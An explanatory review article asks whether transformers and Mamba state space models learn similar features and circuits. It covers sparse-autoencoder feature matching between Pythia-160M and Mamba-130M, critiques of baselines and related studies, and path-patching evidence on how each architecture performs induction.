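# Do transformers and Mamba learn similar features and circuits?

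## The question and the two architectures

Transformers and Mamba are two designs for language models, the neural networks that predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. They differ in how information travels between tokens. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and retrieves information from it through an operation called attention. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in *Mamba* (2023), is a state space model (SSM). It carries a fixed-size state from token to token, and that state must hold everything the model retains from the earlier text.

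Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer such networks into parts that a person can understand, and most of the work so far concerns transformers. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) ask whether mechanistic findings in one model will transfer to others, and they compare a small transformer with a small Mamba model. They report that most of the transformer's features have a similar counterpart in Mamba, and that both models complete repeated patterns by a similar algorithm.

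In 2026 the answer matters for models that people use. Several recent releases are hybrids, which combine attention layers with recurrent layers that carry a fixed-size state. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, IBM's Granite-4.0-H and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H as examples. In Qwen3.5, three out of four layers are recurrent. The Granite models studied in the paper have 40 layers, of which four use attention and the rest use Mamba-2, a successor of Mamba. Methods built to inspect transformers were not designed for most of the layers in such models.

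### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is the conjecture that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. It comes from research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called deliberately speculative: networks consist of features, meaning directions in the space of a layer's activations that respond to a recognisable property of the input; weights connect features into circuits, which carry out particular computations; and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

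Olah and colleagues admitted that they had only anecdotal evidence for the last claim, universality. They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four vision networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. All four are convolutional, so they are much more similar to each other than a transformer is to Mamba. If universality held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and consult it for each new model. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch.

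Two networks share a feature if both contain something that responds to, say, curves, and they share a circuit if they also build and use that feature in the same way. To establish that a circuit is shared, Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to find analogous features over several layers of several models and then show that the same weight structure connects them. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah called the recurrence of circuits the most remarkable part. *Zoom In* also warns that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would correlate strongly and still be different features. That warning applies to any study that pairs features by correlation, including the one by Wang and colleagues.

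We cannot literally apply the test on weights to a transformer and Mamba, because Mamba has no attention heads to compare. The two can still share an algorithm. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term weak universality for models that converge on the same computational patterns but encode them differently. Strong universality would make it easier to reuse detailed findings and the methods that rest on them.

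*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares small transformers that differ only in their random seed, and argues that their features match only after a rotation of the coordinates. So we can count a Mamba feature and a transformer feature as shared if they respond to the same text, but it makes little sense to compare their directions directly.

### One token through each model

Take the sentence "She parked the car near the station", count each word as one token, and follow "station", the seventh.

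A transformer first looks up a vector for the token. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it, and the running sum at each position is the residual stream. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, lightly adapted, layer $l$ computes

$$r_i^{(l)} = r_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)}$$

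where $r_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, $a_i$ the output of attention and $f_i$ the output of a feed-forward network. Only attention moves information between positions. Each attention head turns the residual stream at "station" into a query vector, and turns the residual stream at all seven positions into keys and values. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, scales the results and converts them into weights that sum to one. The head's output is the average of the values under those weights. "Parked" is five positions back, and the head can reach it as directly as it can reach the word next door. The feed-forward network then works on the position by itself. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token.

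Mamba has a residual stream as well, but a single kind of block replaces both attention and the feed-forward network. Wang and colleagues break it down into these steps (the layer index is left out where it does not change):

1. **Projection.** A matrix maps the residual stream to the block's working vector: $x_i = W_{in}\, r_i^{(l-1)}$.
2. **Short convolution.** The block mixes this vector with those of the three tokens before it: $c_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Conv1D}(x_i, x_{i-1}, x_{i-2}, x_{i-3}))$, where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. At "station" the window of four covers "car near the station".
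3. **State update.** The block scales down the old state and adds new content: $h_i = F_a(c_i) \cdot h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$.
4. **Readout.** The current token determines what comes out of the state, and part of the signal bypasses the state altogether: $s_i = h_i (W_c c_i) + W_d \cdot c_i$.
5. **Gate.** A second branch, computed from the residual stream at this position alone, decides how much of each channel passes: $g_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g\, r_i^{(l-1)})$.
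6. **Addition.** The block multiplies the two branches, projects the result and adds it to the residual stream: $r_i^{(l)} = r_i^{(l-1)} + W_o (s_i \cdot g_i)$.

"She parked" lies outside the convolution window. Within this block, information about those two words can reach "station" only through the state.

The important property of the third step is that $F_a$ and $F_b$ depend on the current input. Earlier state space models applied the same update at every token, so they could not choose what to remember. Gu and Dao show what the choice amounts to in the simplest case, where the state is one number per channel and the update reduces to

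$$h_i = (1 - z_i)\, h_{i-1} + z_i\, c_i$$

with $z_i$ between 0 and 1 and computed from the input. When $z_i$ is near 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its state. When $z_i$ is near 1, it wipes the state and starts again from the current token. The real model has several numbers per channel and finer control over writing and reading, but the trade-off is the same.

### Why a fixed-size state might change the features

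Gu and Dao distinguish the two designs by how much they compress the context. Attention does not compress it. The model stores keys and values for every token, so its memory use grows with the text. A recurrent model uses a constant amount of memory, and its quality depends on how well its state summarises the earlier text.

From this one could predict that Mamba's features differ from a transformer's. With limited memory, Mamba might drop some distinctions that a transformer keeps, combine unrelated properties into one feature, or develop special features for managing its state, such as one that marks the end of a document. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, using Mamba-130M, a 70-million-parameter transformer and 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text. For each Mamba feature, they looked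 for the transformer feature with the greatest overlap, measured as the number of tokens where both fire divided by the number where at least one does. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features are strongly aligned with a counterpart.

That percentage is much weaker evidence than it appears. The best overlaps ranged from 0.23 to 0.41, and the threshold for "aligned" was set at 0.35 after this range was known. The study had no baseline from random pairs. Even the best-matched pair fired together on fewer than half of the tokens where either fired. The evidence for crowding is also thin, consisting of a single case that the paper presents as suggestive. One Mamba feature responded to timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while its nearest transformer feature responded only to the line break after a timestamp.

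There is also reason to doubt the prediction from the start. The size limit applies to the state, which carries information between tokens, but Wang and colleagues compared residual streams, which are equally wide in their two models. The limit can affect the residual stream only indirectly, by restricting what information reaches it from earlier tokens. Both models also have to predict the next word at every position, and much of what helps (the current word, its part of speech, the kind of document) needs little long-range memory.

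### From neurons to dictionary features

Comparing two networks piece by piece requires components that exist in both, and individual neurons work badly for comparing transformers with Mamba. Earlier studies correlated neurons between transformers with different random seeds, but those neurons sit in the feed-forward network, which Mamba doesn't have as a separate component. Mamba's nearest equivalent is the values after the SiLU function, and nothing in the design suggests that these should play the same role.

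Neurons are also hard to interpret in a single model because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They attribute such neurons to superposition, in which a network spreads features over many neurons to fit in more features than it has neurons. Two networks could then have identical features but no similar neurons, because each mixed the features differently.

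Wang and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}_{i} x + b^{enc}_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_{i}$$

The encoder gives each dictionary entry a strength $f_i(x)$, and the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's vector $W^{dec}_i$ by its strength and adds up the results. Training minimises the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ plus an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty is needed because 24,576 dictionary entries can be combined in many ways to rebuild a vector of 768 numbers, and it favours combinations in which nearly all the strengths are zero.

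A dictionary feature is a direction in the residual stream, specified by 768 numbers, together with a strength at every token of every text. The numbers don't show a reader what the feature responds to, so researchers collect the passages where it is strongest. One feature from the middle of the transformer fires on the phrase "more or less", in sentences about indifference, economic growth and much else. Other features are vaguer. GPT-4o, which Wang and colleagues used to label features, described one as "specific kinds of intellectual works or parts of them".

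An SAE needs only a vector as input, so the same procedure works on any model with a residual stream. Wang and colleagues trained one on the residual stream after every layer of both models and got about 295,000 features for the transformer and twice as many for Mamba. They concede that an SAE recovers only some of a model's features, and that some of those it finds may be blends of several. The rare features that an SAE misses could be the ones that differ between the architectures.

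### Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M

The transformer is Pythia-160M. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced its model family for this kind of research, with public training data and consistent design choices across sizes. The Mamba model, with 130 million parameters, is the smallest that Gu and Dao evaluated on language. Pythia-160M is larger mainly because it uses separate matrices for embedding input tokens and predicting output tokens. Mamba has twice as many layers because two of its blocks hold about as many parameters as one transformer layer.

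| | Pythia-160M | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Width of residual stream | 768 | 768 |
| Tokenizer | GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX |
| Training text | The Pile, 300 billion tokens | The Pile, 300 billion tokens |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.003 |
| Tokens per training step | 2.1 million | 0.5 million |
| Perplexity on held-out Pile text | 29.64 | 10.56 |

Both models learned from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and split text into the same tokens. This makes it possible to run them on the same input and compare them token by token. It also means that different training data cannot explain a difference between the models. Similarities are harder to attribute to a single cause, because the shared training data may account for much of them.

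Mamba and Pythia-160M still differ in more than architecture. Mamba's training used five times the peak learning rate and about a quarter of the batch size. Mamba is also the stronger model. Gu and Dao report that it has a much lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. The gap is much smaller one size up (8.28 for Mamba against 9.95 for Pythia), so Pythia-160M's score looks unusually poor.

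Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no one can give two architectures the same starting weights or the same path through training. To estimate how much this matters, they also compared Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed. That comparison measures the effect of chance in training, but it does not separate the effect of architecture from the effects of learning rate, batch size or the quality of the finished model.

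## Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues had 12 SAE dictionaries for Pythia and 24 for Mamba, each with 24,576 features. Feature numbers are arbitrary, so feature 880 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 880 in another. To match features between the models, the researchers ran both on the same text and looked for features that fire on the same tokens.

### Max pairwise Pearson correlation

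The text was one million tokens from SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web text. At every token, Wang's team recorded the strength of every feature in both models, which gives each feature a list of a million numbers, nearly all of them zero. For each Pythia feature, they computed the Pearson correlation between its list and the list of every feature in every Mamba layer, and kept the highest value. This is the max pairwise Pearson correlation (MPPC). For Pythia feature $i$ it is

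$$\rho_i^{p \to m} = \max_j \frac{E\left[(v_i^p - \mu_i^p)(v_j^m - \mu_j^m)\right]}{\sigma_i^p\, \sigma_j^m}$$

where $v_i^p$ is the list for Pythia feature $i$, $v_j^m$ is the list for Mamba feature $j$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each list, and $E$ is the average over tokens. The search covers about 174 billion pairs.

The correlation depends on which tokens the features fire on and how strongly. Suppose a Pythia feature has the strengths (4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) on six tokens and a Mamba feature has (1, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0). They fire on the same two tokens. Both have a mean of 5/6 and a variance of 77/36, and their covariance is 23/36, so the correlation is 23/77, or about 0.30. (If the sample had a million tokens and both features were zero on all the others, it would be about 0.47.) If each feature fired equally strongly on both tokens, the correlation would be 1,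 even if one feature were four times as strong as the other.

A low MPPC can therefore mean that Mamba lacks the feature, or that its version responds most strongly to different examples. Several Pythia features can also share a best match in Mamba, so a high average MPPC does not imply that the two dictionaries correspond one to one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* describes a rotation between models, but this does not affect MPPC, which compares activation strengths and not directions.

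### The scores and their reference points

The average MPPC from Pythia to Mamba is 0.681. More than 55% of Pythia's features score above 0.7, and more than 25% score above 0.95.

Even unrelated features would score above zero, because MPPC picks the best of about 590,000 candidates. Wang's team estimated this effect using a random SAE with the same number of features and the same sparsity as Mamba's SAEs. They repeated the calculation 16 times and estimated a less than 1% chance of an average above 0.196. They also matched Pythia's feed-forward neurons with Mamba's values after the SiLU function. The neurons averaged 0.291, against a random baseline of 0.078, and fewer than 15% scored above 0.4. So SAE features match far better than neurons do, as one would expect if the two models mix similar features into their neurons differently.

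The score also needs an upper reference point, since even closely related models will not reach 1. Wang's team computed two such references, which they call skylines. The average score was 0.725 when they compared Pythia with a second Pythia trained from another random seed, and 0.806 when they compared two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia.

These averages suggest that architecture accounts for a small part of the mismatch. The score against Mamba is 0.319 below 1. Changing only the SAE seed lowers the score by 0.194, switching to a second Pythia lowers it by another 0.081, and switching from that Pythia to Mamba lowers it by the remaining 0.044. Differences between averages do not separate causes cleanly, but the SAEs appear to introduce more disagreement than the switch from attention to a state space model.

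Wang's team also compared the scores feature by feature, subtracting each feature's score against the second Pythia from its score against Mamba. The difference was smaller than 0.05 in either direction for more than 60% of features, and between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90%. They conclude that the features with near-zero differences are consistently present in both architectures, but this does not quite follow, because a feature that scores 0.15 against both models also has a difference of zero and has no good match in either. The subtraction does show that most features match almost as well in Mamba as in the second Pythia.

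The gap of 0.044 may understate the real difference, however. A maximum tends to grow with the number of candidates, and each Pythia feature had 589,824 candidates in Mamba but only 294,912 in the second Pythia. Wang and colleagues neither raise nor test this objection, which is an inference from their set-up. When they doubled the size of every dictionary as a robustness check, the score against Mamba rose by 0.020 and the score against the second Pythia by 0.008, which gives a rough idea of the scale of the effect. On the other hand, each Mamba block only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers probably contain many of the same features, and many of the extra candidates would be near-copies. Matching Pythia against every second Mamba layer would equalise the number of candidates.

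Matched features also tend to sit at the same relative depth. A feature in layer $l$ of Pythia's 12 layers usually matches best with one around layer $2l$ of Mamba's 24. Pythia's final layer is an exception, which Wang's team tentatively attribute to a poorer SAE there. The average score is higher, at 0.74, when matching from Mamba to Pythia, even though there are only half as many candidates. They attribute this to more layers in Mamba than in Pythia holding simple features, which match easily. Mamba's first seven layers, for example, mostly match Pythia's first three.

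### Other texts, SAEs and models

Wang's team repeated the comparison under different conditions. This table's last column is the difference between the two columns of scores against other models.

| Setting | Pythia to Mamba | Pythia to second Pythia | Second SAE, same Pythia | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 0.044 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.032 |
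| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.037 |
| Text from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.037 |
| Text from OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.055 |

The score against Mamba ranges from 0.643 to 0.792, so the exact figure of 0.681 means little. The gap varies less. It is largest for the 2.8-billion-parameter models, where all three scores are higher. This is some evidence that the similarity is not limited to very small models, but two sizes are too few to tell whether the gap grows with scale.

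The results are weaker for RWKV, another recurrent language model, which Wang's team tested at 169 million parameters. Pythia's features scored 0.61 against RWKV, but RWKV's features scored only 0.49 against Pythia. Mamba's features scored 0.71 against RWKV, and RWKV's scored 0.55 against Mamba. Many RWKV features thus lack a close counterpart in either of the other models. Wang and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the rest, which seems generous. They did not compare RWKV with a second RWKV or a second set of RWKV SAEs, so we cannot tell whether RWKV has unusual features or its SAEs were less reliable. The scores also provide no evidence that recurrent models resemble each other more than they resemble transformers.

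### Simple features match best

Wang's team inspected matched pairs by hand and found that correlations close to 1 mostly belong to features that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a suffix. More complex features mostly score between 0.3 and 0.8. In one pair with a correlation of 0.355, GPT-4o labelled the Pythia feature as concerning kinds of intellectual works and the Mamba feature as "multisyllabic words related to books, videos, to events". The two features have a similar theme but fire most strongly on different text, as in the toy case. Features that score below 0.2 mostly fire on text with no pattern a person can see.

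To test this on more features, they gave GPT-4o the ten 17-token passages where each feature was strongest and asked it to rate the feature's complexity and the consistency of its passages. Simpler features had a higher MPPC with both Mamba and the second Pythia. Consistency ratings differed between features with an MPPC above and below about 0.2.

GPT-4o's ratings agree only loosely with those of human experts. They account for 29% of the variation (R² = 0.29) in the experts' complexity ratings of 64 features, and 17% in their consistency ratings of 32 features. Random rating errors are more likely to blur a trend than create one, and the scores also fall steadily from Pythia's early layers to its late ones, so the link between simplicity and high MPPC is probably real. The claim that features below 0.2 are meaningless has weaker support. The paper even lists the same pair of feature numbers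 as both an interpretable and an uninterpretable example, with different correlations, so at least one entry is presumably a mistake.

This affects how to interpret the averages. Both models receive the current token as input, so it is unsurprising that both have a feature for an opening bracket. A shared feature for a broad theme would be much better evidence for universality, but for such features a middling MPPC could mean either a looser match or a different feature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say it prevented them from identifying any feature specific to one architecture. The best evidence about complex features is indirect. They also match less well between two Pythias, so their lower scores against Mamba may not be due to the architecture.

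### How much SAEs vary on their own

The score of 0.806 for two sets of SAEs on one model shows that an SAE's features depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Only 30% of features were shared in SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% in SAEs with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so a single SAE misses features that people can interpret.

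Those figures come from TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token. SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind Wang's team used in their main experiment, were more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured the difference on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They called a feature stable if its direction reappeared in at least 95% of other training runs. With about 60 features active per token, 81% of features in L1 SAEs were stable, compared with 52% in TopK SAEs, although the L1 SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. Consistent with this, the score for two sets on the same Pythia dropped from 0.806 to 0.726 when Wang's team used TopK SAEs instead.

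The share of features that match also varies with dictionary size. In one series of SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in a second run fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768. Any percentage of features reported as universal therefore depends on the SAE's settings.

This instability probably undermines the comparison with Mamba less than the 30% figure suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features carry most of the information the model uses. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features fired less often and responded more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. As a group, they also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently.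 If the same happens between Pythia and Mamba, MPPC would understate how much the two models share.

High correlations are also unlikely to arise by chance. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) matched features between SAEs on Pythia-70M by direction, then compared when they fired. The matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the next-best candidates.

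A harder problem is that SAEs miss some features in every run. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most frequent ones. Wang's design was not among the four, but if it has the same bias, the comparison misses nearly all rare features.

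### Would untrained networks match too?

Wang's random baseline replaces the trained SAE with a random one. A stricter control would train SAEs on randomly initialized Pythia and Mamba models and compute the MPPC between the SAEs' features. If the score were high, much of the similarity between the trained models would come from the text and not from anything the models had learned.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to take this possibility seriously. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automatic explanations of the resulting features scored about as well as explanations of features from the trained models. But features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those in the random models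 stayed simple throughout, often firing on a single token. Simple features like these are the ones that match almost perfectly between Pythia and Mamba.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment to the missing control in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They matched features between a trained Pythia-70M and a copy with random weights everywhere except the embedding layer. They then removed pairs that fired on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, along with pairs that shared a feature with another pair. Only about 1% of pairs remained, and the geometric relations among their features were barely similar. This suggests that matches between trained models reflect learning. However, the 1% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 2–4% of pairs remained in their other experiments with SAEs trained for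 equally short periods. The filter also removes many of the single-token matches whose origin is in doubt.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell sharply in a randomly initialised GPT-2, where two SAEs trained on the same random network learned mostly different features. Features from two different random networks therefore seem unlikely to match as well as those of Pythia and Mamba, although Gerasimov and colleagues compared the features' directions, not their firing patterns. On balance, the text alone probably does not explain the average of 0.681, but it is unclear how much it contributes to the quarter of features above 0.95.

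### Two later comparisons

Nagaraj and colleagues report 99.98% alignment based on overlaps of at most 0.41. Overlaps this low are hard to reconcile with Wang's results. The measure ignores the strength of features, so the pair in the toy case would score 1. Two features that detect the same single token should also score close to 1, and Wang's results imply that many such pairs exist.

One possible explanation is that the SAEs had features that fire very often. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens have an overlap of one third by chance, which is close to the study's threshold for alignment. The study also compared only the middle layer of each model, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. It concedes that Pythia's larger dictionary may inflate the matches and that Mamba's smaller one may by itself force unrelated things into one feature.

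*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, a study at ICML 2026, is more careful but less relevant to the question. It compares two-layer transformers with LSTMs and GRUs, two older kinds of recurrent network, on five artificial tasks such as modular arithmetic and matching nested brackets. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs that have similar representations in one model also have similar representations in another, but doesn't compare individual features. On nested brackets, a CKA-based convergence index was 0.90 between the recurrent networks and 0.55–0.68 between them and the transformer. The recurrent networks were also much better at the tasks, so part of the difference may reflect performance rather than architecture.

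Moderate CKA between architectures persisted even when every model performed near chance. Models that had not learned a task could not share a solution to it, so the similarity must have come from the structure of the inputs or from shared crude heuristics. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that CKA between language models was 0.875 before the point where they select an answer and 0.274 after it, and that some of the features they shared had no causal effect on the output. Pythia and Mamba are both competent language models, and MPPC is a finer measure than CKA, but MPPC also measures only activations, not how the model uses them. Showing that two models use their features in the same way requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

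## How Mamba and transformers copy from context

Wang and colleagues tested whether the two models also compute in the same way by altering signals inside Mamba while it performed induction, which means completing a repeated pattern. For example, if A B occurs earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. They chose induction because it is simple and earlier work had already explained how transformers do it.

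### Induction in a transformer

Take a sequence of unrelated words, "violet anchor spoon ladder … violet", and count each as one token. Nothing about English makes "anchor" a likely next word, so a model can only predict it by using the earlier part of the sequence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers do this:

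1. At "anchor", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds information about "violet" to the residual stream. This position now holds both words.
2. At the second "violet", an induction head searches for a position that follows an earlier "violet". Its query matches the key at "anchor".
3. The induction head copies "anchor" from that position and so raises its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

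*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because "anchor" and the second "violet" share no information at first. The induction head can match them only after the previous-token head has copied information about the first "violet" to the position of "anchor". Consistent with this, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

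"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. The sequences are random so that the model can't rely on phrases memorised from its training data. The paper also argues that induction heads may account for most of a transformer's ability to predict better as the context grows. The evidence is causal in small models but mainly correlational in large ones.

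### Induction in Mamba

Wang and colleagues found that Mamba also links the two words and later looks up the link. In the example, the steps are:

1. At "spoon", the short convolution mixes "violet" and "anchor", which both lie in its window.
2. The state update writes this mixture into the state.
3. The state carries it forward past "ladder" and everything else in between.
4. At the second "violet", the readout retrieves what the state holds in connection with "violet", which is "anchor".

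The state can work as a lookup table because of how Mamba writes to it and reads from it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, write out the update in full. Unrolling their equations for a single channel gives the contribution of an earlier position $j$ to the state's output at position $i$:

$$\left(q_i \cdot (d_{ij} \odot k_j)\right) c_j$$

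Here $c_j$ is the convolution's output in that channel. The vectors $k_j$ and $q_i$ come from the convolution's output at positions $j$ and $i$, and $d_{ij}$ describes how much each number in the state has decayed between those positions. The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The formula resembles attention, with $k_j$ as the key, $q_i$ as the query and $c_j$ as the value, but its weights are not normalized to sum to one.

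It also suggests why the convolution matters. For Mamba to answer "violet" with "anchor", its state needs an entry whose key reflects "violet" and whose value reflects "anchor". The key and value come from the same position, so some component must first combine information about both words there. A transformer's previous-token head does this one layer earlier, whereas Mamba's convolution can do it within the same layer.

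### Path patching in Mamba-130M

The evidence for these steps comes from path patching, which *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) formalizes. Researchers run the model on a clean input and an altered one, such as the same sequence with "pepper" in place of "anchor", and save the activations from both. They then run the clean input again, but replace the signal on one chosen route with the signal from the altered input. The change can spread only along routes the researchers allow, and all other signals keep their clean values. If the logit of "anchor" drops, the chosen route carried information that the prediction depends on.

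Wang and colleagues used 128 random sequences per condition and placed the two occurrences of A between 8 and 128 tokens apart. The table gives the range of average effects over five distances.

| Signal replaced in Mamba | Token changed in the altered input | Change in the logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17 state, just before the second A | B | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Layer 20 state, just before the second A | B | −0.7 to −2.0 |
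| Input to the layer 17 state, at B | B | about 0 |
| Input to the layer 17 state, at the token after B | B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Input to the layer 17 state, two or three tokens after B | B | −0.3 to +0.5 |
| Input to the layer 17 convolution, at B | B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Input to the layer 17 convolution, at A | A | −8.3 to −11.4 |
| Input to the layer 17 convolution, at B | A | −1.5 to +0.7 |

The convolution's window includes B at B's own position and at the next three, so changing B alters the output at all four. Mamba could use any of these positions, but only the one right after B matters. The last two rows show that layer 17 takes its information about A almost entirely from A's own position. So earlier layers have not copied A to B's position the way a previous-token head would copy it.

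The results show where the effects occur more clearly than how large they are. With 32 tokens between the two occurrences of A, replacing the state's input at a single token lowers the logit by 16.8, but replacing the whole state lowers it by only 8.7. The paper does not explain this difference and gives no measure of spread. It also describes layers other than 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant, although replacing the layer 12 state lowers the logit by about 2 at the two longest distances, more than replacing the layer 20 state does.

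Path patching also identifies which components matter but not what they compute, as *The Same But Different* (2024) points out. Wang and colleagues did not patch the readout at the second A, so the retrieval step is inferred from the rest of the circuit. They measured only Mamba and took the transformer's circuit from earlier work. They describe the comparison as qualitative and do not quantify how similar the two circuits are.

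*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges. The analysis compares recurrent states at matching positions in repeated sequences, which is weak evidence about mechanism because repeated text could make the states similar whether or not the model uses them to copy. In Wang's experiments, replacing the layer 17 state had about the same effect at a distance of 8 tokens as at 128, so this circuit does not seem to need a long context.

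### The one-token delay

Mamba writes a token's information into the state one position later, which Wang's team call "off by one". The delay is unnecessary because the convolution window at B already covers both A and B, so Mamba could store the pair there, as a transformer does. Wang's team say they do not know why the delay arises or what purpose it has.

They also found it in indirect object identification, a task where the model must choose the right name to complete a sentence. In "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to", the answer is "Brandon". Replacing the input to the state changed the model's preference between the names only when the replacement was made at the token after a name.

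Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had studied a harder version of this task, with three names, in Mamba-370M. They chose this model because it was the smallest Mamba that did the task well, with about 96% accuracy. To find where information about the names moves between tokens, they blocked this movement in all 48 layers and then restored one layer at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most. Layer 39 was always the first they restored.

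The state in layer 39 seemed to receive each name one token late. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's convolution could have caused the delay. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched each of the convolution's inputs individually. At the token after a name, only the input from the previous position mattered, so the shift happens in layer 39's convolution. They could not explain why the convolution does this.

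The study then used the shifted position to change the model's answer. For each name, it averaged the state's input one token after the name over 50 to 100 examples. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. This is stronger evidence than locating the signal, because it shows that a chosen name can be written into the state at that position. However, the averages transferred well only among the three names in the first sentence. Names in the second sentence had a different representation, which must come partly from layers before 39, and the study did not fully trace this.

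### Is it the same algorithm?

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (2025), Arora, Rathi and colleagues reached a more complicated conclusion by training small models from scratch on associative recall. In this task, a model sees key-value pairs, such as "K 4 M 7 P 2", followed by one of the keys, such as "M", and must give its value, 7. The main experiment used 32 pairs per sequence.

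Arora's team corrupted the relevant key in the input, then restored the original representation at one position just before the second layer. If restoring the value token's position brings back the right answer, the first layer has already stored the key there, as in a transformer's induction circuit. If restoring the final query's position brings it back, the first layer has done the whole lookup. In the widest transformer, corrupting the key reduced the probability of the right answer from 100% to 5%, and restoring the value position brought it back to 100%. In the widest Mamba, the probability fell from 90% to 5%. Restoring the value position left it at 5%, but restoring the query position brought it back to 90%.

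On this test, Mamba retrieves the answer directly in one layer instead of doing induction. Arora and colleagues found that the layer's convolution first moves information about the key to another token. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, that token was the next key, and in the other it was the value. The next key comes right after the value, so the nine models show the same delay that Wang's team found. Arora's team define induction as association followed by retrieval, so in the 2026 revision of their paper they do count Mamba's method as induction, even though both stages happen in one layer.

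Mamba failed to learn associative recall when its convolution was removed or its window was shortened to a single token. In a second task, Associative Treecall, an artificial grammar links keys to values that need not be adjacent. On this task, the widest Mamba without the convolution still gave the right answer a probability of 93%, and restoring the value position now recovered most of its performance. It had learned a two-layer method like the transformer's. A state space model can therefore learn this method, but it usually learns the one-layer version when a convolution is available.

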